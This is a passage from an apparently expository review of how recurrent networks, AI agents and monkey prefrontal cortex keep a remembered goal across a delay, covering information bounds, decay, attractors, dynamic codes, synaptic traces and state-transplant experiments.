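In one control, Li and colleagues let the ordinary recurrent state of a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network similar to an LSTM, persist alongside the code, and computed the code from that state at each step. On the task with two decisions, they report measuring only 1.06 bits in the code, although the task required 2 bits and the robot completed 97% to 100% of episodes. Two binary cues have four combinations, and a code with about 1 bit can't distinguish all four if they are equally likely. The rest of the information was in the GRU's state, which the measurement did not cover.

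A table in the same paper lists 1.06 bits after the grasp, when the agent needs only 1 bit, so this number is uncertain. The same control gives a clearer result in a corridor task, where the reading was 1.5 bits and the agent needed 2.0.

A measurement can also be low because the agent doesn't need its memory. When the researchers first trained the robot from camera images, every run held 0 bits in memory during the carry, although the task required 1, and still predicted the correct placement without error. The camera had captured each frame one step late, so the image at the placement already showed which way the arm had gone. A robot can also keep part of a cue in its posture, which a measurement of the network would miss. A low measurement with correct behaviour is therefore a reason to look for another source of the information.

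### Longer delays are harder to learn

The length of the T-maze's corridor does not change how much of the goal an agent must remember, but it does affect the chance that a network learns to remember that much. The table shows how many of eight runs were sufficient with ordinary training.

| Corridor length | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible cues (1 bit) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
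| Four possible cues (2 bits) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One more bit makes a large difference, even though the codebook has room for 4. The decline with one bit is less regular, and the results are quite uncertain with eight runs per cell.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, failures like these could occur because the agent must remember too far back or because a good action takes too long to be rewarded. Ni and colleagues distinguish these two causes and estimate that Bakker's T-maze is demanding in both respects. The networks in the table learned by copying an expert that supplied the correct action at every step, so their difficulty was in learning to store the cue, not in working out which action had earned a reward.

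During training, an error at the junction has to change how the network handles a sign it saw many steps earlier. The usual method, backpropagation through time, traces the error back through every update. Stepleton and colleagues explain that this multiplies the training signal by a matrix at each step, and that the product can shrink towards zero or grow out of control. If 90% of the signal survived each step, 59% would remain after 5 steps and 0.02% after 80. Programmers often cut the sequence into short pieces to save memory, but the network may then never learn to connect a cue in one piece with a decision in another. *Memo* (2025) reports a similar problem for agents that repeatedly summarize their own past. They can eventually do reasonably well, but they need much more training because the signal has to pass through so many updates.

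Li and colleagues found that a more direct training signal helps. They added a temporary exercise in which the network had to predict, from its current code, what the expert would do at a randomly chosen later step. With this exercise, 36 of 40 runs were sufficient across five versions of the two-decision task. When the wait was 20 steps, all eight runs with the exercise were sufficient, while doubling the length of ordinary training produced none. The code was the same size throughout, so limited capacity had not caused the earlier failures.

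Another failed attempt trained the network to copy the internal state of a transformer that could see the whole history. At most two of eight runs were sufficient in any version. The transformer could look back at the cue when the placement came, so its state during the wait did not need to contain the cue.

Networks also learn more reliably when they have more codes than the minimum. A 3-bit cue requires eight codes. With exactly eight, none of 24 runs was sufficient, even with an extra training signal. With 16 codes, 15 runs were sufficient, and with 24 codes, 23 were.

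These failures are specific to very small memories. On the T-maze of Ni and colleagues, a GRU with 128 numbers in its hidden state solved the task in all eight runs at lengths up to 50 and in seven of eight at length 100. The network with 16 codes, trained in the ordinary way, succeeded in only one of eight runs at length 10. Ordinary agents therefore likely have much more memory than their task requires, and the theory does not determine which part of it they use.

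### The same bit can be a goal, a destination or a fact

The theory counts all distinctions that matter for behaviour, not only those between goals. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for agents that always know their goal but not which of several environments they are in. If two environments call for different actions at a state that any good agent reaches in both, the agent's memory at that state must differ between them. The theorem also covers agents that make small mistakes. Suppose the agent's shortfall in each environment is a tenth of the value lost by a wrong action, after adjusting for discounting and for how often the agent reaches the state. Someone who saw only the agent's memory at that state could then tell two equally likely environments apart at least 90% of the time. The argument resembles the one for the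 T-maze, but here the agent remembers a fact about its surroundings.

We can know how many bits an agent must remember and still know little about what they represent, as in the maze with water and food. Suppose the cue names water or food, and a map shown with it marks which is in the west arm and which is in the east. All four combinations of cue and map are equally likely, and the agent always starts in the south.

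If the map never appears again and nothing moves, "find water, which is in the west" and "find food, which is in the west" are compatible, so the agent can forget whether it was looking for water or food. It needs at least 1 bit of memory, which holds the destination. If water and food may trade places during the delay and a new map appears at the junction, the old destination is useless. The minimum is still 1 bit, but that bit must hold the goal. If the same map reappears and nothing has moved, either bit will do. Compatibility isn't transitive in this case, and both ways of sorting the histories have the same entropy, so the theory gives no reason to expect one over the other. An experimenter has to move the water and the food to find out which bit an agent has stored.

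The theory also doesn't specify where the memory is stored. Li and colleagues knew where their networks stored the cue because they had blocked every other path that could carry information from one step to the next. An ordinary recurrent network can spread the same distinctions across its whole hidden state and mix them with unnecessary information.

The theorem establishes that the required information must persist throughout the delay. But the pattern that represents each class can change between steps, as long as the network's updates never merge two classes. One way to keep them apart is to settle into an attractor, a state the network returns to after a small disturbance.

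## How a stored goal survives the delay

Attractors are one way to keep a cue after it has gone. A network can also hold the cue in activity that fades slowly or keeps changing. A brain may hold it in the connections between neurons while the neurons are quiet. These methods fail in different ways, and a probe trained at one moment of the delay and tested at another should give different results depending on the method.

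### Slow decay

Suppose a unit holds +1 after the left sign and −1 after the right sign, and every update multiplies that number by a gate value f between 0 and 1. After T steps, a fraction f^T remains. After 100 steps, 37% remains if f = 0.99 and 90% if f = 0.999. After 1,500 steps, less than a millionth remains if f = 0.99 and 22% if f = 0.999.

The units of an LSTM behave much like this. Stepleton and colleagues give the update as

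m(t) = g_input × ĥ(t) + g_forget × m(t−1),

where m is the stored value and ĥ is a proposed new one. The network computes both gates from its input and its previous state. If g_forget is close to 1 − g_input, the unit keeps a running average of its inputs in which recent ones count for more. The GRU has this constraint built in. People often picture the gates as valves that are either open or shut, but Stepleton and colleagues point out that they are probably often somewhere in between, so a stored value usually leaks.

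A running average that forgets slowly also takes in new information slowly. If f stays at 0.999, a sign that appears for a single step adds only a thousandth of its value to the average. Gates avoid this because they depend on the input, so the network can learn to set f near 0 when the sign appears and near 1 in the corridor.

A faded trace still has the right sign, so an agent without internal noise could act on a very weak one. With noise, accumulated error can reverse the sign. Suppose each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. After 100 steps at f = 0.99, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 0.33, almost as large as the 0.37 that remains of the cue, and the agent turns the wrong way in about 13% of episodes. At f = 0.999, the accumulated error is larger, at 0.48, but 0.90 of the cue remains, and the agent turns the wrong way in 3% of episodes.

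Stepleton and colleagues linked fixed averages in a chain in their network, so that each one averages the output of the one before over a longer period. As the cue moves down the chain, it slows and its timing becomes less precise with every link. The agent can still read the cue late in the delay, but from different units than at the start.

### States that correct small errors

A unit can also correct errors caused by noise. For example, a unit may follow the update x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)), where tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1. This unit has three *fixed points*, which are states that the update leaves unchanged, at 0 and about ±0.96. If noise pushes the unit from 0.96 down to 0.5, the next values are 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95. Each update shrinks a small error near 0.96 to about a sixth of its size but nearly doubles one near 0, so a unit disturbed from 0 soon moves toward one of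 the other two fixed points.

This unit can hold the T-maze's one bit, and errors of 0.05 per step would practically never flip it. If something does push it past 0, it settles at the opposite value and keeps no trace of the original. A bistable goal is therefore either intact or completely wrong, rather than gradually becoming unreliable as a decaying goal does.

The same stability makes the goal hard to replace. An opposing input that lasts one step must be stronger than 1.9 to flip the unit from 0.96. *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* (2025) discusses this problem for networks that see two cues, separated by a delay, and must report whether they match. The first cue selects one of two fixed points, and the second has to move the network to one of four others. The fixed points used during the delay must therefore be only weakly stable, which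 seems to require fine-tuning.

More fixed points can hold more goals. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, trained a recurrent network to have 25, one for each cue. They sent a brief pulse into the network through random connections, and after the pulse ended they applied the rule

ΔW_ij = −λ [r_i(t) − r_i(t−Δt)] r_j(t−Δt),

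where r_i is the activity of unit i and W_ij is the connection to it from unit j. If unit i's activity is rising while j is active, the rule weakens the connection between them, and if it is falling, the rule strengthens the connection. This slows the network down. After as few as 12 rounds of training, the fixed points attracted nearby states. Each pulse then left the network near one of them, and it settled there by itself. Twenty-five fixed points could hold up to 4.6 bits, but this network did not have to choose any actions, so the experiment shows that cues can select lasting states without showing that an agent would use them.

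Networks that learn a task may not form a fixed point for each thing they remember. In another experiment, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained 100 networks to remember two marked numbers from a stream and report their sum. They restricted the networks so that a single variable, κ, described each one's recurrent activity. In the 97 that succeeded, κ drifted very slowly from any value between 0 and 2, so a stored number barely changed before the trial ended. At least half of these networks finished training with only one fixed point.

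*A ghost mechanism* (2025) describes networks that hold a cue by passing slowly through a region where a fixed point almost exists. A simple example is dx/dt = r + x². With r slightly above 0 there is no fixed point, but x takes about π/√r units of time to get past 0, which is 99 units for r = 0.001. The slow passage also acts as a timer, because the network leaves the region at about the moment when it has to respond. If the delay were much longer than in training, a network with true fixed points could still hold the cue, but one that relies on slow passage would lose it.

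### A direction on a ring

Some goals vary continuously, such as a direction to look or walk in. Neuroscientists study them with a task in which a monkey fixes its gaze on the centre of a screen, a spot flashes somewhere around it, and after a few seconds the monkey must look at where the spot was. Suarez-Perez, Harish and Hansel (2021), in *Network mechanisms of working memory*, model the neurons as a ring, ordered by the direction to which each responds most strongly. The connection between neurons with preferred directions θ and ξ has the strength

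J(θ − ξ) = J₀ + J₁ cos(θ − ξ),

so neurons with similar preferences support one another more than neurons with opposite ones. If J₁ is large enough, activity gathers into a "bump", and the position of the bump's centre is the remembered direction.

The network restores the bump if noise changes its height or shape. But every position on the ring is equally stable, so nothing pushes a displaced bump back to where it started. If noise moves it 1° per step in a random direction, the typical error is 10° after 100 steps and 20° after 400. Suarez-Perez and colleagues cite recordings in which monkeys' errors correlated with shifts in the responses of prefrontal neurons, as expected if the bump drifts. Researchers have also seen lasting bumps in fly brains, where they represent a direction.

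In one version of their model, Suarez-Perez and colleagues separate the direction from the mechanism that preserves it. One group of neurons is a bistable switch that any cue turns on. The switch then keeps a second group, which forms the bump, active enough to maintain it after the cue has gone. A probe on the switch could reveal that the network is holding a direction, but not which one. Silencing the switch would still erase the direction, so this is another case in which ablation identifies a part that is needed to keep the goal but doesn't store it.

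*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) points out that small changes to a network can destroy a continuous line of fixed points, such as a perfect ring. An apparent ring in a trained network is more likely to be a few fixed points joined by paths along which the network's state moves slowly. The network this paper examines has two such fixed points. Suppose the stored angle follows dθ/dt = −0.001 sin θ. A direction of 90° then shifts by about 6° in 100 steps, which may not matter, but after several thousand steps almost every direction has ended up near 0°. This drift is systematic, so averaging over many trials would reveal it, whereas random drift would average out.

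*A nonlinear hidden layer enables actor-critic agents to learn multiple paired association* (Kumar, Tan and colleagues, 2021) gives a simulated agent a bump attractor. The agent has to find a hidden reward in a square arena with walls 1.6 m long. Each of six cues has its own reward location, and the agent starts from the middle of a randomly chosen wall, so it can't succeed by memorizing a turn. It receives the cue for 5 seconds, while it can't move, and must then find the reward without the cue. Each cue starts a bump in a different group of neurons.

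The score was the time the agent spent near the correct location, as a share of the time it spent near any of the six. Random visits would give 16.7%. Agents with the bump attractor matched or exceeded the roughly 36% that animals reached in a similar task, while agents without it stayed close to chance. When the researchers presented a distractor 30 seconds into the trial, the original bump survived 82.8% of the time.

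Kumar and colleagues built the bump attractor by hand and trained only the connections to the neurons that choose movements and predict rewards. Their results therefore show that a lasting bump is enough for this task, but not that an agent would learn to form one. The bump represents the cue itself, and the trained connections link it to a place.

Agents without a nonlinear layer between their inputs and their movements performed at chance even in a version of the task where the cue stayed on throughout. If an agent only adds the cue to its position, the cue has the same effect on its movements everywhere. But to reach a target, the agent must go north when it is south of the target and south when it is north of it, so the cue's effect has to depend on the agent's position.

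### Patterns that change while the goal stays readable

A remembered goal can persist even if no unit holds a steady value. Suppose a cue s is +1 or −1 and the hidden state is

h(t) = (s cos ωt, s sin ωt).

The two goals always lie on opposite sides of the origin, so a probe trained at the right moment can tell them apart perfectly. But the pattern rotates, and a probe trained at the start uses only the first number. Its accuracy falls to chance after a quarter turn, and after half a turn it gives the wrong answer every time.

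If there is also a third number that stays at 0.5s, a probe that reads only this number works throughout the delay. Researchers call such a fixed set of directions in activity a *stable subspace*. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back*, a review, describes evidence that changing activity in monkey prefrontal cortex contains one. Without one, the neurons that use the memory would have to adjust as the code changes.

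An ordinary probe can miss a stable subspace. At the start of the delay, the two goals differ most in the rotating part, so a probe that weights each number by this difference has weights (1, 0, 0.5). After half a turn, the rotating part contributes −s and the steady part only +0.25s, so the probe is wrong every time. If the researcher trains the probe on states from a whole rotation, the rotating part averages out and the probe relies on the steady number. When a probe trained at one moment fails at another, that is weak evidence that there is no stable code.

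In *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) analysed recordings from four monkeys in three versions of the eye-movement task. The population code changed while the monkeys saw the cue, stored it and responded, but the geometry of the representations remained stable. Stable geometry doesn't guarantee a stable subspace. In the two-number example, no fixed probe works throughout, even though the distance between the goals never changes.

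The code may change because that is a good way to store the cue in the first place. This is the theory of *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding in the prefrontal*, which reports a matching pattern in monkey recordings. A small network shows how it could work. Let x be a lasting value and y a short-lived one, with

x(t+1) = x(t) + 2y(t) and y(t+1) = 0.5y(t).

A cue of size 1 that enters x leaves a memory of size 1. If the same cue enters y instead, x starts at 0 and grows to 2, 3, 3.5 and finally 4, so the memory ends up four times as strong. A probe trained just after the cue would read the memory from y, and would fail later because the memory is then in x.

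Neurons differ in how long their activity lasts. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* (Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues, 2018) compared four prefrontal regions in monkeys. The remembered location was strongest in ventrolateral prefrontal neurons whose activity was naturally more stable over time. In rats and mice, by contrast, prefrontal neurons seldom fire throughout a delay. They tend to fire one after another instead, as *Dynamically changing neuronal activity supporting working memory for predictable and unpredictable durations* notes.

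### Loops in agents that repeat a maze

A *limit cycle* is a closed loop of states that attracts nearby states. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li and colleagues report limit cycles in agents with three kinds of network: simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, a newer recurrent design. They trained the agents on mazes and on video games such as Jumper. In the mazes, the agent sees only the 3 × 3 squares around it. It attempts the same maze repeatedly, and its hidden state is not reset when it returns to the start after each episode. Once the agent has found a good route, its hidden state follows a closed loop.

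To measure how stable the loop is, they run the agent twice, with a tiny disturbance in one of the runs, and follow the distance δ between the two:

λ = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ log[δ(t+k+1)/δ(t+k)], summed from k = 0 to K − 1, with K = 1,000.

The terms in the sum cancel, leaving log[δ(t+K)/δ(t)]. If the distance shrinks by 1% per step, λ is about −0.01. In trained agents λ was mostly negative, so disturbances died out, but it was positive in untrained networks.

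An agent can have a negative λ and a limit cycle without remembering a goal. One example is a unit with the update x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + o(t), whose input o repeats the sequence 1, 0, 0, 0. From any starting value, x soon cycles through 1.07, 0.53, 0.27 and 0.13, and λ is about −0.69. The cycle arises because the input repeats and the effect of the starting value fades. If a cue had set that starting value, only about a thousandth of it would remain after ten steps.

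Repeated episodes supply such an input. Li and colleagues explain the loops this way, but they argue that the resets alone are not enough. The loop must also produce actions that lead to the same observations the next time around. They started networks from 100,000 random hidden states, fed them repeated observations, and kept only the loops that met this condition. They found such loops in trained networks but not in random ones.

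This makes it likely that the loop is a product of training, but an agent without any memory could meet the condition too. If every square on the route looks different and the agent has learned which way to go from each, its actions lead to the same observations in every episode, and any hidden state that follows the observations also loops. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025), an earlier study of a GRU maze agent, is even less suited to answering the question. Li and Liu collected hidden states partly by feeding the network a fixed sequence of observations over and over, so the repetition came from the experimenters.

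Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives better evidence of memory. They inserted states from the loop for the best route into an agent, keeping only the dimensions that correlated most strongly with the agents' routes and randomizing the rest. The agent typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of about 250, without the usual exploration. When they randomized only the strongly correlated dimensions, the advantage disappeared. The hidden state therefore contains something about the maze that the agent would otherwise have to discover, which could be the goal's position, the maze's layout or just the route. An experimenter could isolate memory of the goal by giving the agent two different cues in the same maze and comparing its hidden states along a stretch where the observations are identical.

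Some loops arise without repeated episodes. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) trained more than 35,000 networks to report a cue after a delay. The networks relied on either slow points or limit cycles, depending on the task and the learning rate, so two networks that behave identically may store the cue differently. A loop can hold a cue if the cue determines which loop the state enters, or where on a shared loop it is.

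### Traces in the connections

The brain can also change the strength of a connection for a short time. In the model that Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks proposed in 2008, a neuron that fires lets calcium into its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. The calcium makes the synapses release more of their chemical transmitter at the next signal. *The synaptic correlates of serial position effects in sequential working memory* describes the model with two variables, u for the probability of release and x for the fraction of transmitter still available:

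du/dt = −u/τ_f + U(1 − u)r
dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_d − uxr.

Here r is the neuron's firing rate, U sets how much each signal raises u, and the strength of the synapse is proportional to ux. If τ_f is 1.5 seconds and τ_d is 0.2 seconds, then a second after the neuron stops firing, x has recovered almost completely, while u has fallen only halfway back to its resting value. So for a second or two, the neurons that responded to the cue have stronger synapses than the others, even if none of them is firing.

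*A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* explains that a signal to all the neurons, with no information about the cue, may be enough to recover the cue by reactivating the group with the strengthened synapses. The group may also reactivate spontaneously, which refreshes the synapses and extends the memory. Between reactivations, the strengthening again decays slowly, and u shrinks with a gate value of about 0.993 per 10-millisecond step.

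In a simulation of such a network, u and x carry over from one step to the next, so they are part of its hidden state. An experimenter who copied only the firing rates from one run to another would not transfer the goal, and might wrongly conclude that it isn't stored in the network's state.

Behaviour alone may not reveal how a network holds a memory. Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022) trained networks with and without short-lived synaptic changes to remember an object (*Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*). Both kinds kept the memory when a distractor appeared midway through the delay.

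### One probe at two moments

A researcher can compare these methods by training a separate probe at each moment of the delay and testing it at every other moment. The table shows the result expected under each method when the probe reads only the activity of the units or neurons.

| How the cue lasts | Trained and tested late in the delay | Trained early, tested late |
|---|---|---|
| Slow decay in the same units | Works until noise swamps the trace | Works about as long |
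| Fixed points | Works | Works, if the network had already settled |
| Bump on a ring | Works, with growing errors | Works, with growing errors |
| Changing pattern without a stable subspace | Works | Falls to chance or below |
| Changing pattern with a stable subspace | Works | Depends on how much the probe relies on the stable part |
| Synaptic trace with silent neurons | Fails until something reactivates the neurons | Fails, but may work after reactivation |

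If a probe trained early in the delay fails later on, the researcher can train a new one on the later activity. If the new probe works, the code has changed. If it fails too, the goal may be absent, silent or in units that nobody recorded. To tell a silent goal from an absent one, the researcher can send a general signal to all the neurons, which should bring back only a silent goal.

A probe can also mislead researchers when they combine many trials. Suppose each neuron fires in one burst per trial, at a random time, and the burst lasts a fifth of the delay. Its firing looks steady when averaged over trials, although it is silent for four-fifths of the delay in any one trial. The population can hold the cue throughout the delay if different neurons burst at different times, but if they all burst together, their activity holds it for only a fifth of the delay. Probes trained on many trials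 could perform above chance at every moment in both cases, so researchers have to look at many neurons in the same trial to tell the two apart.

### The dispute over monkey prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists have had a similar disagreement for years about working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. Fuster and Alexander trained monkeys to remember a visual cue across a delay. According to *Working Memory in the Service of Executive Control Functions*, they found many cells in the prefrontal cortex, and in a connected part of the thalamus, that were more active throughout the delay. Funahashi, Goldman-Rakic and colleagues then used the eye-movement task. *Controlling Working Memory Operations by Selective Gating* describes prefrontal neurons from this work that fired more when the cue had appeared at one angle and less when it had appeared at the opposite angle.

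The monkey has to look where the cue was, so the remembered place and the planned eye movement always coincide in this task, just as destination and turn do in a plain T-maze. The basic task therefore can't establish whether the lasting activity corresponds to preparing the movement, though *Controlling Working Memory Operations by Selective Gating* reports that it does not.

*Delay-Period Activity and Executive Functions of the Prefrontal Cortex* summarizes a 2018 exchange between two groups of researchers. Constantinidis and colleagues argued that persistent firing represents the remembered information and determines how well the animal performs. Lundqvist, Miller and colleagues replied that this persistence is largely an artefact of averaging over trials, and that activity within a single trial is sparse and comes in bursts.

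Probes that record hundreds of neurons at once have since let researchers examine single trials. Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, recorded 8,225 units, mostly one neuron or a few neurons each, in 25 sessions with three monkeys. For each moment, they trained a classifier to distinguish the cue's location from the opposite one. Averaged across trials, the classifier worked throughout the delay, but in single trials its confidence repeatedly dropped to chance. Periods of high confidence, which the researchers called "On", lasted 192 milliseconds on average, and periods of low confidence, called "Off", lasted 146.

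A noisy classifier's confidence will sometimes drop even if the memory is steady, so Panichello and colleagues used half of the neurons to identify On and Off periods and examined the other half. In that second half, the cue's location explained 8.2% of the variation in firing during On periods and 0.7% during Off periods. Classifiers trained only on Off periods did not reliably beat chance, which makes it unlikely that the neurons had switched to another code.

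They then looked for a synaptic trace in pairs of neurons whose spikes tended to follow each other within 10 milliseconds. The set of such pairs depended on the remembered location, and the difference was clear during Off periods. That fits the synaptic theory, but spike timing measures synaptic strength only indirectly. The researchers also had to combine many trials to find the pairs, so the analysis can't show that the trace lasted through any single delay.

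In *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (2025), Mozumder, Wang, Constantinidis and colleagues reached a different conclusion after recording from two monkeys over 13 sessions. In one example trial, the combined firing of 253 units was above its earlier level in 57 of 60 successive time bins. The cue in that trial was at the location to which the recording site responded most strongly. The same site showed almost no persistent increase for another location, so an experimenter who tested only that location could have concluded that there was no persistent activity.

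They also looked for moments when neurons with the same preferred location all stopped firing. Shared pauses would produce longer gaps in the combined firing than independent pauses would. To estimate what chance would produce, they mixed neurons' activity from different trials. They found no sign of shared pauses, and the combined firing was more regular than in the mixed data. This suggests that the neurons take turns to cover the delay.

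But Mozumder and colleagues also found Off periods, and monkeys were more likely to make errors in trials that contained more of them at the site's preferred location. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Panichello and colleagues report that average firing in Off periods returned to its spontaneous level rather than stopping, so a test for silence could miss a population that is still firing but no longer represents the cue.

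The cue may also have still been present elsewhere in the brain. Mozumder and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal and parietal cortex at the same time in 7 further sessions. During prefrontal Off periods, parietal neurons' preference for particular locations weakened by 30.3%, and during parietal Off periods, prefrontal neurons' preference weakened by 11.7%. In the area used to define the Off period, the preference weakened by more than 75%, partly because the researchers had selected moments when those neurons carried little information. The lapses are therefore partly shared, but most of the information in the other area survives them.

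Another finding also casts doubt on whether Off periods are specific to memory. Mozumder and colleagues compared neurons recorded together with artificial populations that combined neurons from different trials. Accuracy was lower for neurons recorded together in 7 of the 13 original sessions, as one would expect if they lose information at the same moments. But the gap was similar while the cue was still on the screen, when the monkey didn't have to remember it.

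Both experiments only recorded activity, so they can't establish whether the monkeys relied on firing, synapses or both. Interfering with the synapses would be a more direct test. *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory* discusses a newer model by Mongillo and Tsodyks in which a slower strengthening of synapses also records when each item arrived. The model predicts that disrupting this process would impair an animal's memory for the order and timing of items but not its memory for the items themselves.

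## Whether the network holds the goal, and in which part

An experimenter can interfere with memory far more precisely in an artificial network than in a monkey, because they can copy or overwrite every number in the network. That only helps if the network holds the goal. An agent can also keep a cue outside the network, in its position, its posture or, if it runs on a language model, notes it writes to a file.

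### Pushing the agent away from its reminder

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, compared two agents in a T-maze with a wide corridor. A cue tile at the start of the corridor is grass if the reward is on the left and sand if it is on the right. The agents see only one tile in each direction. One agent has an LSTM layer and the other has no internal memory. Both reach the reward in at least 97% of episodes, and both walk on the side of the corridor where the reward will be, so watching them doesn't reveal which one remembers the cue.

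The researchers then let each agent walk most of the corridor and pushed it to the opposite wall. The LSTM agent still reached the reward with a probability of 0.996 after either cue. For the other agent, the probability was 0.107 after grass and 0.004 after sand. Guessing would have succeeded about half the time, but this agent went to the wrong end almost every time. Its position near one wall was its only record of the cue, so the push was in effect a state transplant that replaced that record with the opposite one.

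The LSTM agent had the same reminder and didn't need it, so staying close to a wall doesn't prove that an agent relies on the wall. The push also tests only the reminder the experimenter suspects. If an agent recorded the cue in how far it had walked, a push to the side would leave that record intact.

Agents can start using such reminders by accident. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports that agents in five settings came to use a trail as memory because their movements left one behind. The paper defines external memory by its effect on the internal capacity an agent needs to learn a good policy. A small network that does well on a memory task may therefore hold very little in its own memory.

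### Looking at a target that has gone

An agent can use part of its own body in the same way. Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Embodied Memory Through Gaze Control*, gave macaques and a recurrent agent the same task in virtual reality. A target appeared briefly at a random place on the ground, and the subject had to steer to where it had been with a joystick and stop. With no stable landmarks, the subject had to judge its own movement from the way the ground flowed past. Each movement changed the target's direction and distance from the subject, so the subject had to keep updating its memory, unlike in a T-maze, where it only has to remember a single bit.

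The macaques and the agent both learned to keep their eyes on the place where the target had been, even though neither was rewarded for particular eye movements. Their gaze drifted away from that place over the trial, and the farther it drifted, the farther from the target they stopped. Late in the trial, gaze predicted the stopping place better than it predicted the target, as did the activity of neurons in the macaques' posterior parietal cortex and of units in the agent's network.

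Two experiments on the agent are evidence that the eyes don't merely follow a goal that the brain or network holds elsewhere, a possibility that the findings above leave open. In the first, Zhang and colleagues trained agents with different amounts of noise in the hidden state. Agents that could move their eyes kept performing well at noise levels where agents with fixed eyes failed. In the second, the researchers displaced the agent's eyes by up to 75°, and its steering errors matched the displacement in direction and size.

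They did not displace the macaques' eyes. *Tracking the Mind's Eye* (Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues, 2020) provides the nearest evidence from primates: people navigated to a hidden goal less precisely when they had to keep their eyes fixed. Fixation removes the reminder, but it also changes the visual motion that people use to judge where they are going, which could also explain the loss of precision. In *Primate Gaze Behavior Reflects Change of Mind in a Naturalistic Navigation Task*, Choi, Alefantis and colleagues (2026) showed humans and monkeys two goals in sequence and found that eye movements predicted when they would switch from one to the other. The eyes therefore reveal which goal a primate is pursuing, but the goal may be stored elsewhere.

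In the artificial agent, the goal is stored partly in the hidden state and partly in the direction of the eyes. If an experimenter copied only the hidden state from one run into another, the eyes in the second run would still point at that run's original goal. The copy could therefore fail to transfer the goal, or transfer it only partly, even though the network holds some of it.

### The layer that holds the cue

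A model that only reads a list has no position or posture to use as a reminder, and its actions don't change its later inputs, so the recall task of Park and Yang is a cleaner place to look for a stored cue. In the full version of the task, the cue names up to ten keys, and ten questions follow the list of key–value records. Only the cue marks some records as more important than others. With 1,024 records and 256 possible values, the list contains 8,192 bits of values but the ten answers contain only 80, so a model given the questions in advance can ignore almost all of the list.

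The model was a small version of RWKV-7, a recurrent design for language models, with four layers and 16,384 numbers in its state. Given 1,024 records, it recalled 95% of the values whose keys the cue had named and 7.5% of the others. A transformer recalled all the values with or without the cue.

The recurrent model relies on the cue only when it can't keep the whole list. With 128 records, the cue raised accuracy by 28 percentage points in the model above, by 77 points in a model with half as many numbers in its state, and by almost nothing in one with four times as many. The largest model learned to use the cue only after training on longer lists. An agent with plenty of room may therefore not store the cue.

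For the cue to govern what gets stored, a model of this kind needs at least two layers. In simplified form, each layer updates its state S by

S(t) = d(x(t)) × S(t−1) + w(x(t)) × (the key and value in x(t)),

where x(t) is the layer's input, d sets how much of the old state remains and w sets how strongly the layer writes the new record. Both d and w depend on the input but not on the state. In a model with one layer, the input is just the current record. If the record has key 7, w is the same whether or not the cue named key 7, so the layer can hold the cue but can't use it to decide what to write.

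A second layer solves the problem. The first layer stores the cue, and its output when key 7 arrives depends on whether that key matches the cue. This output is the second layer's input, so the second layer can write strongly for key 7 and weakly for everything else. An LSTM doesn't need the extra layer, because it computes its gates from its previous state as well as its input.

The state transplants are consistent with this account. Park and Yang copied states immediately after the cue, before the list began. The first layer's state was enough to restore cued recall, but the states of layers 2 to 4 were not. In the language model that read a grid, by contrast, patching a single layer never changed the move.

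After the list, however, copying the first layer's state from a cued run produced 0 correct answers out of 128, no better than leaving the recipient alone. Only copying the states of all the layers transferred cued recall. That makes sense if the recipient had already discarded the value, since a cue can't bring it back. To find where the values were, the researchers changed one value in the list and calculated how much each layer contributed to the resulting change in the answer. The contributions were 0.0, 9.2, 4.9 and 4.7 for layers 1 to 4.

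The first layer was still necessary at that point. When the researchers replaced its state with its state from an uncued run, recall fell to 7%, although the other layers had already stored the values. Replacing any other single layer left recall between 30% and 57%. The model therefore seems to use the cue a second time, when it answers.

The cue must also have persisted in the first layer throughout the list, because that layer receives only the tokens, with nothing from the layers above, and the list was the same in both runs. As in the corridor of the T-maze, a difference that is still there at the end must have been there at every step.

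In further tests on three training runs, copying the slowly decaying half of the state into an uncued run transferred most of the benefit of the cue, while copying the quickly decaying half did not. The model therefore appears to hold the goal through slow decay, like the leaky units discussed earlier.

The researchers were less successful at writing a cue by hand. They trained probes to detect cued keys and added the probes' directions to the first layer's output, but recall stayed at the uncued level. Recall was just as low when they added a random direction. Adding states from real cued runs at the same point also failed, so the problem may have been the location rather than the direction.

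This is the clearest case of researchers tracing a cue to one part of a recurrent network, but the evidence is limited. RWKV-7 learned to use the cue in all three runs of a separate test, but the transplants come from a single run, and another run might keep the cue in the second layer and use it in the third. The task is also synthetic, and its cue doesn't specify a place to reach. The question later repeats the key, whereas a T-maze agent gets no reminder at the junction. The transplants also provide little evidence about whether the cue can be separated from other information in the state, because immediately after the cue the state holds nothing else that a transplant could disturb.

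### A name to match, or an instruction to follow

Recurrent models trained on ordinary text use a cue much less sensibly. Park and Yang gave them a list of short fictional biographies and told them beforehand whom the question would be about. Of the designs they tested, only RWKV-7 responded reliably. Telling it to remember person A raised its recall of A by 46 points, but telling it to *ignore* A also raised that recall, by 35 points, when a model that followed the instruction should have done worse.

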